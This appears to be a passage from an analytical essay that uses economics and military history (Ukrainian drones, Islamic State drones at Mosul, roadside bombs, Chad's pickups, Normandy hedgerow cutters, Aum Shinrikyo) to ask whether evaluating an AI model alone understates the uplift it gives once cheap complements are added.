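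The same logic supports the rival claim that tests overstate uplift. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) argue that common measures of a job's exposure to AI overstate how many workers AI will displace, because they add up the risk task by task and miss the remaining bottlenecks. A model that scores 95% on nine skills and zero on a tenth averages 85.5%, but it cannot do a job that needs all ten unless something else supplies the tenth.

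### Where the arithmetic breaks down

These calculations treat the steps as independent, which they often are not. Suppose that one person in ten is handy and always succeeds at both steps of the washing machine repair, while the other nine always fail at both without help. The average unaided chance at each step is still 0.1, but 10% of people now finish the repair with neither aid, instead of 1%. Giving everyone the model leaves this at 10%, because the people it helps still cannot replace the part. If the aids raise the average chances to 0.8 and 0.9 as before, and help the other nine people independently at the two steps, about 72% finish with both. The model therefore adds nothing when tested alone, but raises the success rate of people with the wrench from 10% to about 72%, a ratio of 7.2 instead of 1. The stand-alone test understates the uplift whether it is measured as a difference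 or as a ratio.

A person can also have limited time to divide among the steps. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a worker who hands one task to a machine spends the time saved on the remaining tasks. Someone who uses an AI to find the fault in five minutes has the rest of the afternoon to struggle with the part. The AI may therefore improve results on a step it gives no direct help with, and a test of diagnosis alone would not measure that improvement.

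Repeated attempts make an even bigger difference. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that lets AI carry out several steps in a row, has a person check only the final result, and repeats the chain until it works. The chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The person's expected time is the time needed to instruct the AI and check the result once, divided by that chance. In one example, the three steps have chances of 0.95, 0.3 and 0.9, so the chain fails about three times in four. Each attempt takes four units of the person's time, for an expected total of 15.6. Assigning each step separately to the person or the AI, whichever takes less of the person's time, would take 35.4.

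Repeated attempts can turn complements into substitutes. Suppose the person with the washing machine can make 20 independent attempts. The chance of at least one success is then about 0.18 with neither aid, 0.81 with the model, 0.85 with the wrench and almost 1 with both. The model adds 0.63 when tested alone but only 0.15 when the person also has the wrench, almost the reverse of the result for a single attempt. With 20 attempts, the wrench alone is usually enough, and adding the model mainly saves time by cutting the average number of attempts needed from about 11 to 1.4.

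Repetition can also get someone past a bottleneck. A person who tries a step with a 1-in-100 chance of success 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through it. But this works only if attempts are easy to repeat, failures are easy to recognize, and the person's luck or method changes between attempts. Someone who lacks a skill may fail in the same way every time. Attempts that use up scarce materials or attract attention are hard to repeat. A one-attempt test is therefore a poor guide to work that someone can check and repeat on a computer, though it is a better guide when each failure is a serious setback.

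The arithmetic also assumes a fixed goal, but people choose goals that suit their resources. In Kremer's model, firms choose how complicated a product to make, and those with less skilled workers choose simpler ones because each extra task is another chance to ruin the product. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* describes an economy in which a problem anywhere in a production chain can cut output substantially, but consumers switch easily between finished goods, so income depends disproportionately on the most productive parts of the economy. An actor with several possible routes to a goal is in a similar position, because the weakest step limits each route but the actor needs only the best one.

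Suppose the person with the model and the wrench can choose between two broken machines. The first would be worth $500 once repaired but needs the scarce part, so the expected return is 0.0072 × $500 = $3.60. The second would be worth $100 and needs an ordinary part, so the expected return is 0.72 × $100 = $72. Almost anyone would choose the second. An evaluator who tested only the first repair would find that the model added 0.0063 to the chance of success, and would miss the 0.63 it added to the repair the person would attempt. Testing only the harder goal is reasonable if the threshold covers only harms as severe as that goal would cause, but not if the easier goal would also cause enough harm to count.

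## Which cheap additions changed what armies and insurgents could do?

Soldiers have sometimes made a weapon or vehicle far more useful by adding something cheap to it. Official historians and defence institutes have recorded what several of these additions cost, how fast they spread and what followed.

Many cheap additions began with the people who used the equipment. In *The Future of Military Innovation Studies* (2006), Adam Grissom found that the main theories of military change were all top-down, with senior officers or civilian leaders pushing a reluctant organisation. He pointed to well-documented changes that had started in the field, which scholars call bottom-up adaptation.

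### Drones in Ukraine

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine had artillery, but its small units had few ways to see distant targets. A crowdfunded programme called the Army of Drones gave them small drones with cameras, many of them consumer models. According to *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield* (Fried, 2025), the programme supplied units down to company level and trained thousands of operators, who used the drones for reconnaissance and to correct artillery fire. The drones and artillery were complements, because gunners waste most of their shells on targets they cannot see, and a camera drone cannot destroy a target by itself.

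From 2023 the first-person-view (FPV) drone became Ukraine's standard drone. Its pilot sees through the drone's camera using goggles and usually flies the drone into the target. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, notes that FPV drones became central to the war effort especially because Ukraine was at times short of shells. They partly replaced artillery and were most useful to units that had few shells.

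Fried estimates that most drones in the war cost between €300 and €5,000. *Ukraine Kills Russia's $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (Chiu, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a $400 drone destroyed a helicopter worth 47,500 times as much. That comparison covers one successful strike and excludes the cost of drones that missed.

Molloy counts seven Ukrainian companies making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022 and more than 500 companies making 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, a 900-fold increase. In July 2026, President Zelensky said that Ukraine was making 10 million drones of all types a year and aimed for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). In November, Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, estimated that Ukraine would make 8 to 9 million FPV drones that year (RBC-Ukraine, *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9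 мільйонів FPV-дронів*). Russia, which had adopted the same weapon, planned to make more than 7 million.

Ukraine's defence procurement agency also received almost 3.7 times as many drones in 2026 as in the same period of 2025, according to *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026). This figure covers only one buyer, and it can rise because of a larger budget as well as higher production.

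The direction of these figures is much more certain than their exact size. Molloy puts monthly drone consumption in 2024 at about 10,000, and Fried puts monthly deliveries that year at 20,000. But CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024, or more than 160,000 a month. The lower figures may cover only some types or units, so a growth rate that uses either one as its starting point could be much too high.

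### How much of the damage do drones cause?

Published estimates of the share of losses caused by drones are all high, but they measure different things. Fried attributes up to 75% of combat losses on both sides to drones. Molloy attributes about 80% of battlefield casualties to them, and 60 to 70% of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. The equipment figure also appears in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, by Watling and Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence institute. They drew on visits to Ukrainian brigades in November 2024 and January 2025, and describe their work as field notes rather than an academic study.

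Later figures are even higher. Zagorodnyuk writes in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026) that drone units make up 20% of Ukraine's personnel and cause over 80% of enemy casualties. In September 2026 the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov put drones' share of battlefield strikes at 95% (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). The share of strikes is a poor guide to the share of casualties, because one artillery strike may wound several people and many drone strikes wound nobody.

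Ukraine's defence ministry also publishes a count, which attributes 302,000 Russian casualties to drones between 1 January and 25 October 2026, about 1,000 a day, according to ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026). The ministry says every strike was recorded on video and verified. Video is better evidence than most armies have for artillery, but the count comes from one of the warring parties, and video cannot always show how badly someone was hurt.

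If Firsov's estimate is right, Ukraine made roughly 7 million FPV drones in the same period, or about 23 for each casualty. The ratio is rough because some drones were aimed at vehicles, some were still in storage, and other types of drone caused some of the casualties. But it suggests that the weapon's effect depended on using large numbers of drones. Jamming and physical protection stop many drones, and RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* states that in most cases only a small fraction reach their targets.

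Drones have changed how Russian infantry attack. Firsov said they advanced in groups of 30 to 50 early in the war and now come in groups of two to four. But Fried finds that neither side has achieved a strategic breakthrough through drones alone.

### A cheap addition to a cheap drone

Some Ukrainian drones also carry a small computer that takes over steering for the final approach once the pilot has chosen the target, so the drone can complete its flight even if jamming cuts the radio link. One manufacturer told CSIS that its module cost around $50 to $100.

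CSIS estimates that guidance of this kind raises the success rate of strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and that an attack often needs one or two drones instead of eight or nine. These estimates are consistent, since a pilot needs 6.7 attempts on average for one success at a 15% success rate, and 1.3 at 75%. CSIS describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, but its ranges allow anything from 3.5-fold (20% to 70%) to eightfold (10% to 80%).

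Assuming a $400 drone, a $100 module and the middle of each range of success rates, adding the module would raise the price of each drone by 25% but cut the average cost of a successful strike by about 75%, from about $2,700 to about $670. Like a larger token budget, the module is useless by itself.

These estimates come from interviews and describe conditions around 2024. CSIS spoke to dozens of people, and several from different military organisations and companies agreed on the figures, but some of them make or sell the equipment. Nobody assigned the modules to pilots at random, so the comparison would exaggerate the effect of guidance if pilots used it mostly in good conditions or against large targets. "Success" is also a loose term, since the drone could reliably hit a tank but not a particular weak point, and might disable the tank without destroying it.

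The benefit also depends on the pilot's skill. CSIS reports that missions with small, low-cost FPV drones usually succeed 10 to 15% of the time, while highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50% of the time. If guidance raised everyone's success rate to 70–80%, ordinary pilots would gain 55 to 70 percentage points and the best pilots 20 to 50. The module therefore partly substitutes for skill. Soldiers can learn to use it in half an hour to a day, so more people can carry out strikes.

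Guidance cannot explain much of the damage drones had done by then. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built. Fitting the addition to a new type of drone could also be slow. A company selling a similar kit told CSIS that this took several weeks to a month, which is fast for military procurement but much slower than one would expect for such a cheap part.

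### Who spread the drones

Zagorodnyuk describes Ukraine's approach as bottom-up, with hundreds of firms and volunteer groups, close contact between manufacturers and frontline units, and research inside combat formations. In Russia, the state plays a much larger role in choosing and producing new weapons. Russia has still matched much of Ukraine's output, so bottom-up development is not the only way to spread an addition once someone has shown that it works.

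Ukraine's government also did a great deal. Drones went from a crowdfunded spotting aid in 2022 to a regular part of assault formations by late 2024, and by then brigades had their own drone companies. The armed forces created formal drone specialities and a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces. The $400 price of an FPV drone covers none of this, nor does it cover the pilot, the training, the reconnaissance drone that finds the target or the network that passes on the target's location.

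### Islamic State's hobby drones around Mosul

Islamic State had far less of that support when it used similar aircraft to defend Mosul, which Iraqi government forces fought to retake from October 2016 to July 2017. The group already had small munitions and fighters who knew the city, but no air force. It had used hobby drones for filming and reconnaissance since 2014. In Mosul it also used them to attack from above, so its fighters could hit soldiers behind cover without exposing themselves.

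The Islamic State's drones were ordinary consumer goods. The group widely used DJI's Phantom range of quadcopters, and one model, the Phantom 4, went on sale in 2016 for $1,399. In *The Islamic State and Drones* (2018), Don Rassler of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point traced the group's purchases to at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. He found that at its peak in 2017, the group carried out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombing attacks a month in Iraq and Syria.

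The group reached that peak about half a year after its first known deadly drone attack, in October 2016. General Raymond Thomas, then head of US Special Operations Command, said in 2017 that about 70 drones had flown in one 24-hour period of the battle, and that the Iraqi advance had nearly stopped. American and allied aircraft controlled the sky, but they had little effect on drones that were so small and flew so low.

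The physical damage was more limited. Islamic State claimed that its drones killed or wounded 39 Iraqi soldiers in one week early in 2017. American commanders put Iraqi losses in the battle at 774 killed and 4,600 wounded by late March, or about 230 a week. If the claim was true, the drones' toll that week equaled about a sixth of average weekly losses, and Islamic State had chosen which week to publicize. Ukraine's ministry claims that its drones cause about 7,000 casualties a week. The aircraft have improved since 2017, but much of the difference must come from having millions of them, thousands of trained pilots and a state to pay for both.

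Islamic State had some organisation. Captured documents show that its drone unit used standard forms to record each flight's purpose and outcome, so crews could learn from one another's failures. Audrey Kurth Cronin's *Power to the People* (2020), a history of how weapons spread to terrorists and insurgents, helps explain why this was enough. She argues that such groups rarely adopt the most advanced technology, and prefer tools that are cheap, easy to get, simple to use and more useful when combined with other new technologies. Hobby drones fit that description well because their manufacturers had already done the difficult work of making them easy to fly.

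### Roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan

Iraqi insurgents had plenty of explosives after the American-led invasion of 2003, because nobody had secured many of the old army's munitions depots. But they had no good way to use them against a much stronger army, since anyone who got close enough to attack a convoy was likely to die in the return fire. The roadside bomb let attackers choose the place and be at a safe distance when the convoy arrived.

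The Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization, the Pentagon body responsible for countering the bombs, put their average cost at $265 in 2009, a figure that *Wired* published in 2011. The bombs spread as many separate insurgent groups copied what worked from one another, without a central programme. According to the Brookings Institution's *Iraq Index*, they caused a small share of American deaths in Iraq in 2003 and about half in 2005.

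A 2007 Congressional Research Service report by Clay Wilson attributed more than 60% of American combat casualties in Iraq, and more than 50% in Afghanistan, to the bombs, counting both killed and wounded. These percentages overstate how many casualties the bombs added, because without them insurgents would have caused some of the same casualties with rifles, rockets and mortars.

The Pentagon's counter-bomb organisation received about $18 billion between 2006 and 2011, according to the US Government Accountability Office. Robert Gates, who was defence secretary for most of that time, writes in *Duty* (2014) that the military also bought some 27,000 heavily protected vehicles for about $40 billion. This spending partly reflects how much the United States was willing to pay to protect its soldiers, so comparing it with the bomb's $265 cost can exaggerate the bomb's cost-effectiveness. A poorer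 or more callous government facing the same bombs would have spent much less.

### Armed pickup trucks in Chad

In 1987, Chad's army defeated Libyan armoured forces in northern Chad in a campaign known as the Toyota War, after the army's pickup trucks. Chad had experienced desert fighters, and France and the United States had supplied it with anti-tank missiles. A missile crew on foot could not catch a tank or escape from one, but a light truck could carry the crew to the side or rear of a Libyan position and away again before the tanks could respond.

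Kenneth Pollack's *Arabs at War* (2002) reports that in the first large battle, at Fada on 2 January, Libya lost 784 soldiers and 92 tanks, while Chad lost 18 soldiers and three trucks. By September Libya had lost about $1.5 billion worth of equipment in the war. Chad's trucks were civilian models at civilian prices, and the emergency military aid that Washington approved for Chad in December 1986 totaled $15 million.

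The truck was only one reason for Chad's success in 1987. The missiles were modern weapons that Chad could not have made, French aircraft protected the south of the country, and Libya's troops were badly led and had low morale. Chadian fighters had also used light vehicles for years before 1987 without similar results. Then several changes came together within a few months. The missiles arrived, and Libya's main Chadian allies changed sides, bringing their knowledge of the north with them. Hassan Djamous, the Chadian army's commander, then built his attacks around speed. A test of the pickup in 1985 would have shown that it was useful, but not that it could help defeat a tank brigade.

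### Hedgerow cutters in Normandy

In the summer of 1944, the American army in Normandy had thousands of tanks but little room to use them. Thick earth banks topped with hedges divided the countryside into small fields. Tanks exposed their thinly armoured undersides when they climbed the banks and were easy targets if they stayed on the roads. *Busting the Bocage* (Doubler, 1988) reports an estimate that a tank company would have to break through 34 hedgerows to advance a mile and a half, and blasting gaps in all of them would have taken an impractical amount of explosives.

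Several units devised attachments that let a tank push through a hedgerow bank without climbing it. Sergeant Curtis Culin of the 102nd Cavalry Reconnaissance Squadron devised the best known. Much of the metal was battlefield scrap, so making them mainly took labour. General Omar Bradley, who commanded the US First Army, saw a demonstration on 14 July and ordered as many as possible. According to Martin Blumenson's official history, *Breakout and Pursuit* (1961), ordnance troops had assembled more than 500 by 25 July, when the army began its breakout, Operation Cobra. By then, three out of every five tanks in the First Army had one.

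Before Operation Cobra, the First Army had advanced only about seven miles in 17 days in the western part of its front. In the week after Cobra began, American forces advanced more than 30. The faster advance had several causes besides the cutters. About 1,500 heavy bombers struck the German line first, the defenders were close to exhaustion, and British attacks near Caen were holding most of the German armour there. Once the line broke, many American tanks used the roads. Doubler gives much of the credit to new tactics in which tanks, infantry and engineers worked through each field together. Nobody measured what the cutters contributed by themselves, so Normandy is good evidence of how fast an addition can spread, but not of how much it achieved.

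### Missing steps, quick feedback and many variants

Each addition supplied a step that its users had been unable to carry out, or could carry out only at great cost.

| Case | Already available | Step the addition supplied | Published cost | Time to spread | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, drones | Artillery, small munitions | Seeing and precisely hitting distant targets | Mostly €300–5,000 each | About two years to become part of assault formations | Volunteers, over 500 firms and the state |
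| Ukraine, guidance | FPV drones | Steering the final approach despite jamming | $50–100 for one maker's module | In use by 2024, on a small share of drones | Specialist firms selling to drone makers |
| Mosul | Small munitions, no air force | Attacking from above | $1,399 for one common model | About six months from first deadly attack to peak | Islamic State's drone unit |
| Roadside bombs | Looted munitions | Attacking without facing return fire | $265 on average in 2009 | About two years to reach half of US deaths in Iraq | Many separate insurgent groups |
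| Chad | Anti-tank missiles, desert fighters | Getting into range and away again | Civilian truck prices | Months, once the missiles arrived | National army with foreign support |
| Normandy | Tanks | Leaving the roads | Scrap and labour | 11 days from demonstration to 60% of tanks | Small units, then army ordnance |

Most of these additions were like the wrench in the washing machine example, which helps someone who can already find the fault. Their value came mostly from the tanks, missiles or munitions they made usable, and had little to do with their price.

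The users also found out quickly whether an addition worked. Tank crews could see whether they got through the hedgerow, and drone pilots watch the result on a screen. *Speed and Risk* (Schwennesen, Halferty Hardy and Remler, 2026) puts the average innovation cycle in Ukraine at six months, with frontline technicians passing results back to designers, who drop whatever fails in combat. Smaller changes happen faster. Fried reports that drones need software updates every four to six weeks to keep up with jamming.

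Many people were trying different versions at the same time. At least one American tank battalion had its own hedgerow device before Bradley saw Culin's, and Ukraine's 500 companies are in effect running hundreds of experiments. If each of 100 groups independently has a 2% chance of finding an addition that works, there is an 87% chance that at least one succeeds, and the others can then copy it. Most failures go unrecorded, so improvisation looks more reliable in hindsight than it was for any one group.

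Copying an improvisation on a large scale usually took institutional support. Nina Kollars studied the cargo trucks that American soldiers armed and armoured against ambushes in Vietnam and Iraq. In *Military Innovation's Dialectic* (2014), she argues that soldiers' improvisation and official procurement depend on each other, since soldiers find out what is needed and the institution can supply it in quantity. Culin's squadron alone could not have equipped 60% of an army's tanks in 11 days. The roadside bomb is the main exception among these cases. Insurgents needed no ordnance department because munitions were already scattered across the country and each group could make its own bombs.

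## Does military history show that judging a tool by itself understates its effect?

People who tell the story of the hedgerow cutter already know that it worked, so such stories are weak evidence of how well people judge tools in advance. A fair test would compare an assessment of the tool by itself, written before anyone had found the addition, with what the combination later achieved. It would also count the additions that soldiers tried and abandoned, because a general claim about stand-alone judgements has to cover those too.

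An assessment can also turn out too low because the tool later improved or because officials ignored a sound warning. Neither case would show that assessors underestimate a tool by leaving out additions to it.

### What experts expected of drones

Experts warned about armed drones long before Mosul. RAND, a think tank that does much of its work for the US government, predicted in *Future Air and Missile Threats* (2002) that global trade would make the drones cheaper and easier to get. Dennis Gormley of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies also thought the growing market for military and commercial products posed serious problems for defence planners.

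The closest thing to a formal assessment is *Evaluating Novel Threats to the Homeland* (Jackson, Button and colleagues, 2008), which studied whether terrorists would use drones or cruise missiles against the United States. RAND, which published the study, summed up the danger as a "niche threat". According to SpaceNews, the study favoured law enforcement and limits on proliferation over sensors and interceptors, which it found too costly for a threat of that size.

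The "niche" assessment looks far too low beside Mosul and Ukraine, but the study was about attacks on American soil. Jackson and colleagues also held that individual threats "cannot be assessed in isolation", and asked which of an attacker's problems a drone would solve and when an attacker would prefer it to other weapons. The Phantom 4, from a range of drones that Islamic State used, went on sale eight years after the study, so a judgement that was right about the drones of 2008 could be badly out of date by 2016 even if nobody had overlooked anything that could be added to them.

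There appears to be no published official estimate of what a consumer quadcopter could do for insurgents that dates from before Islamic State began flying hobby drones in 2014. Without one, nobody can measure how much judging the quadcopter by itself understated its effect.

Other forecasts were too high, at least for their time. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) quotes the military analyst T. X. Hammes, who wrote in 2016 that even insurgent and terrorist groups would be able to project force "at intercontinental range". The hobby drones that Islamic State used in autumn 2016 could cover only part of a city.

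### What the Pentagon knew about roadside bombs

The Pentagon had better warning of roadside bombs. The Department of Defense Inspector General's audit *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008) found that the department had known about the threat from mines and improvised bombs for years before the Iraq war. It had also known that mine-resistant vehicles were available, but had not bought them for wars of this kind. Stars and Stripes' *Early '90s report says Humvee was a deathtrap* describes military reports from 1991 and 1994 that urged the Pentagon to develop armoured vehicles.

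In February 2005, Marine commanders in the field urgently requested 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles. The office handling the request stopped work on it in August because the head of the Marine Corps had decided to buy a better-armoured version of the Humvee, the standard light military vehicle. In May 2007 the defence secretary made mine-resistant vehicles the top purchasing priority, and by November 2008 the Pentagon had shipped more than 12,000 of them.

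Officials had a sound assessment but did not act on it for years, and more realistic testing would not have corrected that failure. The warnings are not proof that anyone forecast the bombs' full effect, though, because a person can know that mines threaten vehicles without predicting that cheap bombs will cause half of an army's deaths.

There seems to be no published assessment of Chad's pickup trucks, the hedgerow cutters or Ukraine's guidance modules that was made beforehand, so none of the cases passes the full test. In some of them, judging the tool by itself would probably have understated its effect, but that conclusion is drawn in hindsight.

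### Forecasts of mass-casualty terrorism

Forecasts of terrorism with unconventional weapons have mostly been too high. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that American public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. In 2008 an official US commission predicted an attack by 2013, most likely a biological one, but no mass-casualty biological attack followed.

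*What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (Adalja, 2015) connects the commission's prediction with a standard account that scientific advances had reduced the skill required and that dangerous organisms were easy to find in nature. That account focuses on the parts of the job that had become easier. This is the same mistake as averaging a model's scores on ten skills when the job requires all ten.

A failed forecast does not prove that the danger was small, because governments may have prevented an attack after hearing the warning. Still, these predictions should be weighed against the battlefield stories, because experts who noticed one component getting cheaper or easier expected too much from it, at least within the period they named.

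### The additions nobody remembers

American troops in Iraq bolted makeshift armour onto their Humvees. Like Culin's hedgerow cutter, the armour was cheap, inventive and devised by soldiers. But it didn't remove the bottleneck, which was the Humvee's vulnerability to bombs, due partly to its light weight and flat underside.

Historians know about this failure because it became part of a scandal. Most failed additions leave no such record, and even failures of great public importance can attract little study. Bleek notes that most analysts of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo focused on its successful chemical attacks or its strange beliefs and paid far less attention to its failed biological programme, presumably in part because there was so little information about it.

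An invented example shows how much this can distort an average. Suppose soldiers try 100 additions to a weapon. Ninety change nothing, eight double the weapon's effectiveness and two multiply it by ten. The average multiplier is

(90 × 1 + 8 × 2 + 2 × 10) ÷ 100 = 1.26

A historian who finds only the two great successes will report a multiplier of ten, which is about eight times too high. Collecting more famous cases will not correct the error, because those cases also became famous by succeeding.

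The average is the wrong number for some purposes, however. If everyone can see which addition worked and copy it, they will all get the tenfold improvement, and the 90 failures will matter little. But if a person working in secret has to pick one addition without knowing which works, 1.26 is the better guide. The famous cases come mostly from armies and insurgencies whose members copied one another, so even a complete record of their attempts would not give the right multiplier for someone working alone.

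### Aum Shinrikyo and the limits of money

Aum Shinrikyo had more resources than almost any other terrorist group that has sought unconventional weapons. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) describes the cult's impressive resources, dedicated personnel and high motivation. The cult still failed to create a biological weapon that could cause mass casualties. An analyst who counted its money, staff and equipment as rungs on Musheno's ladder would have judged it much closer to such a weapon than it was.

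Rosenau attributes part of the failure to the organisation's paranoid, fantasy-prone and sometimes violent atmosphere, which made sound scientific judgement difficult. He suggests that cults may be the groups least suited to such complex work.

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. Fox News, in its report on the study, described the cult's efforts as often bumbling but said persistence was the key to its 1995 chemical attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 13 people and injured more than 6,000. Danzig and colleagues stress that terrorists need time for trial and error. Aum had years, and repeated attempts made up for some of its poor management, but it still fell far short of its aims.

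One cult is weak evidence about groups in general, but state weapons programmes had similar problems. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) compares the large American and Soviet programmes with smaller ones, including South Africa's and Aum's. It found that having the necessary information and expertise did not guarantee success. Results also depended on organisation, management and whether colleagues could learn from one another. Secrecy made all of this harder by limiting whom people could talk to.

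She later expanded the argument into a book, which several scholars discussed in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016). Drawing on the book, the roundtable gives an example of tacit knowledge: researchers adapt standard procedures to their own conditions and rarely write down the changes. It also shows that poor management does not always stop a programme. Soviet scientists worked under rigid plans and sometimes faked results, but the Soviet Union still produced biological weapons on an enormous scale. Lynn Eden, who introduced the discussion, asked whether the argument would still hold with newer gene-editing tools, but left the question open.

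Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that whether a state or group adopts a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much the organisation has to change. Few navies could afford aircraft carriers or reorganise themselves around them. Suicide bombing cost little, but some established militant groups were slow to adopt it because it did not fit the way they already worked. A low price therefore removes only one obstacle. Hobby drones were unusual because they were cheap and also required little organisational change.

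### Have drones transformed war?

Some scholars doubt that even successful drones changed war as much as people think. Calcara and colleagues studied the heavy use of military drones weighing more than 600 kilograms in the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh (a territory Armenia and Azerbaijan fought over in 2020). They found that drones did not favour the attacker, make weak states equal to strong ones or end close combat.

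Azerbaijan's drones worked alongside artillery, electronic warfare and special forces in the victory that was supposed to be the best example of a drone revolution. Turkey also supplied equipment, skilled operators and experience. In the decisive battle, for the city of Shusha, fog kept the drones from attacking armoured vehicles. About 400 Azerbaijani soldiers, who had marched for five days through forests and ravines, fought some 2,000 defenders at close range.

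Calcara and colleagues call drones "a significant force multiplier" when an army uses them with other systems. This supports the idea that complements matter, but gives much less support to the idea that cheap ones do, because radar, aircraft and trained crews are expensive. Someone who judged a drone by how it performed for Azerbaijan would overestimate what it could do for a poor army facing good air defences.

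Stephen Biddle, a scholar of military strategy, made a broader objection in *Back in the Trenches*, a 2023 essay on Ukraine. According to a summary by the Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies, he argued that the tools were often new but produced mostly familiar results. He also argued that how armies use technology often matters more than the technology itself, and that both sides had adapted in ways that greatly reduced the effect of new equipment. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, added that drones had given neither side a decisive advantage, in part because commercial technology spreads quickly to the enemy (CNAS 2024).

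The war has changed since then. Calcara and colleagues limited their conclusions to the drones of the time, and Biddle wrote before Ukraine was making drones by the million. Later estimates attribute most casualties to drones, and Russian infantry now attack in much smaller groups. A paper published by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that these developments amount to a revolution in military affairs, a structural change in how wars are fought. It also cites the trouble Iranian drones have recently caused American and Gulf forces.

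Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Suppose two armies each lose 100 soldiers a day, and a cheap weapon then doubles the damage both can do, so each loses 200. A scholar interested in who wins would find little change, because neither army has gained an advantage, even though twice as many soldiers are dying. Capability thresholds are meant to limit harm, so the number of deaths is the more relevant measure. Biddle's point about adaptation still matters, because fewer soldiers die when they spread out and take cover.

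### How multipliers shrink

The mine-resistant vehicles show how much a countermeasure can reduce a weapon's effect. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, Marines in the field were four to five times less likely to be killed or injured in one than in a Humvee with improved armour, a reduction of 75 to 80% with no change to the bombs. The comparison is rough because commanders did not assign vehicles to missions at random. Getting 12,000 vehicles into the field also took almost four years from the Marines' urgent request. The same cheap weapon would therefore have received very different ratings in 2005 and 2008.

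An added tool can also suddenly become unavailable if it depends on somebody else's service. In late 2025, Russian units began controlling cheap drones through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) reports that one low-cost type with an average range of 30 kilometres could then reach targets up to 100 kilometres behind the front. Russia had no official access to Starlink and relied on smuggled terminals. In early February 2026, SpaceX blocked unregistered terminals at Ukraine's request.

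Russia's long-range attacks soon weakened. A Ukrainian commander expected Russia to need about six months to find a replacement for Starlink. A drone operator quoted in The Star's *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* (2026) thought the Russians had lost half their capacity to attack. A NATO official quoted in Hancock's *Ukraine Advances in Zaporizhzhia After Russian Troops Lose Starlink Access* (2026) said Ukrainian forces had gained ground after the cut-off.

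These are early impressions from one side and its supporters. In the same weeks, on 10 February, Russia's own internet regulator also decided to slow down Telegram, a messaging app that many Russian units used to share coordinates and drone footage (Kolomychenko, 2026, *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia’s Military?*). Kolomychenko expected inefficiency rather than collapse, because the army still had radios and cables. Russian forces also looked for ways around the Starlink block, including recruiting Ukrainians to register terminals for them. In the south, a Ukrainian spokesman said that Russia was making fewer attacks with small drones but more with glide bombs.

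Ukraine was vulnerable in the same way. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that on 14 October, during a dispute between the American and Ukrainian presidents, Ukrainian drones began losing their satellite connections at speeds above 160 kilometres an hour. The limit fell to between 60 and 80 kilometres an hour the next day, then rose again. NV's *Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h* (2026) reports that one Ukrainian corps said it had cancelled some missions.

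AI models differ in the same way. A company can cut off someone who uses a model on its servers, although that person may return under another name. It cannot take back an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. An assessment should therefore give less weight to a complement that a company can withdraw than to one that people can keep.

### Armies, lone wrongdoers and software

Armies have advantages that most would-be misusers of AI lack. Ukraine appears to use more than 20 small drones for each casualty they cause, and a state that makes millions of drones can sustain that rate. A person with materials for only one attempt can't make up for a failure by trying again. Soldiers also practise every day and openly discuss what went wrong, while someone planning a crime has to hide both the practice and the mistakes, a handicap that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found in secret programmes.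 Battlefield multipliers are therefore likely to be too high for a lone wrongdoer.

Software can spread faster than military hardware and is easier to test. Fitting a guidance kit to a new type of drone could take weeks, but a program that makes an AI model more useful can reach anyone with an internet connection on the day its author publishes it, and the thousandth copy costs no more than the second. A person can also test software in private, see at once whether it works and try again. One person can therefore get much of what armies gained from numbers and open feedback, as long as the task can be done entirely on a computer. Defenders benefit from fast copying too, since a company can fix a service for all its users at once.

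The analogy is therefore closest for entirely digital work. It is weakest for work that requires a person to handle materials, run equipment or manage a team, where Aum is a better guide than the Ukrainian drone pilots.

AI evaluators can repeat a test with a complementary tool added, which military planners could rarely do. Nobody in 1985 could have rerun the war in Chad with missiles on pickup trucks, but an evaluator can connect a model to a cheap program and test it again the same day. For digital tasks, a direct measurement is better evidence than any number of historical comparisons.

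### A direction, but no correction factor

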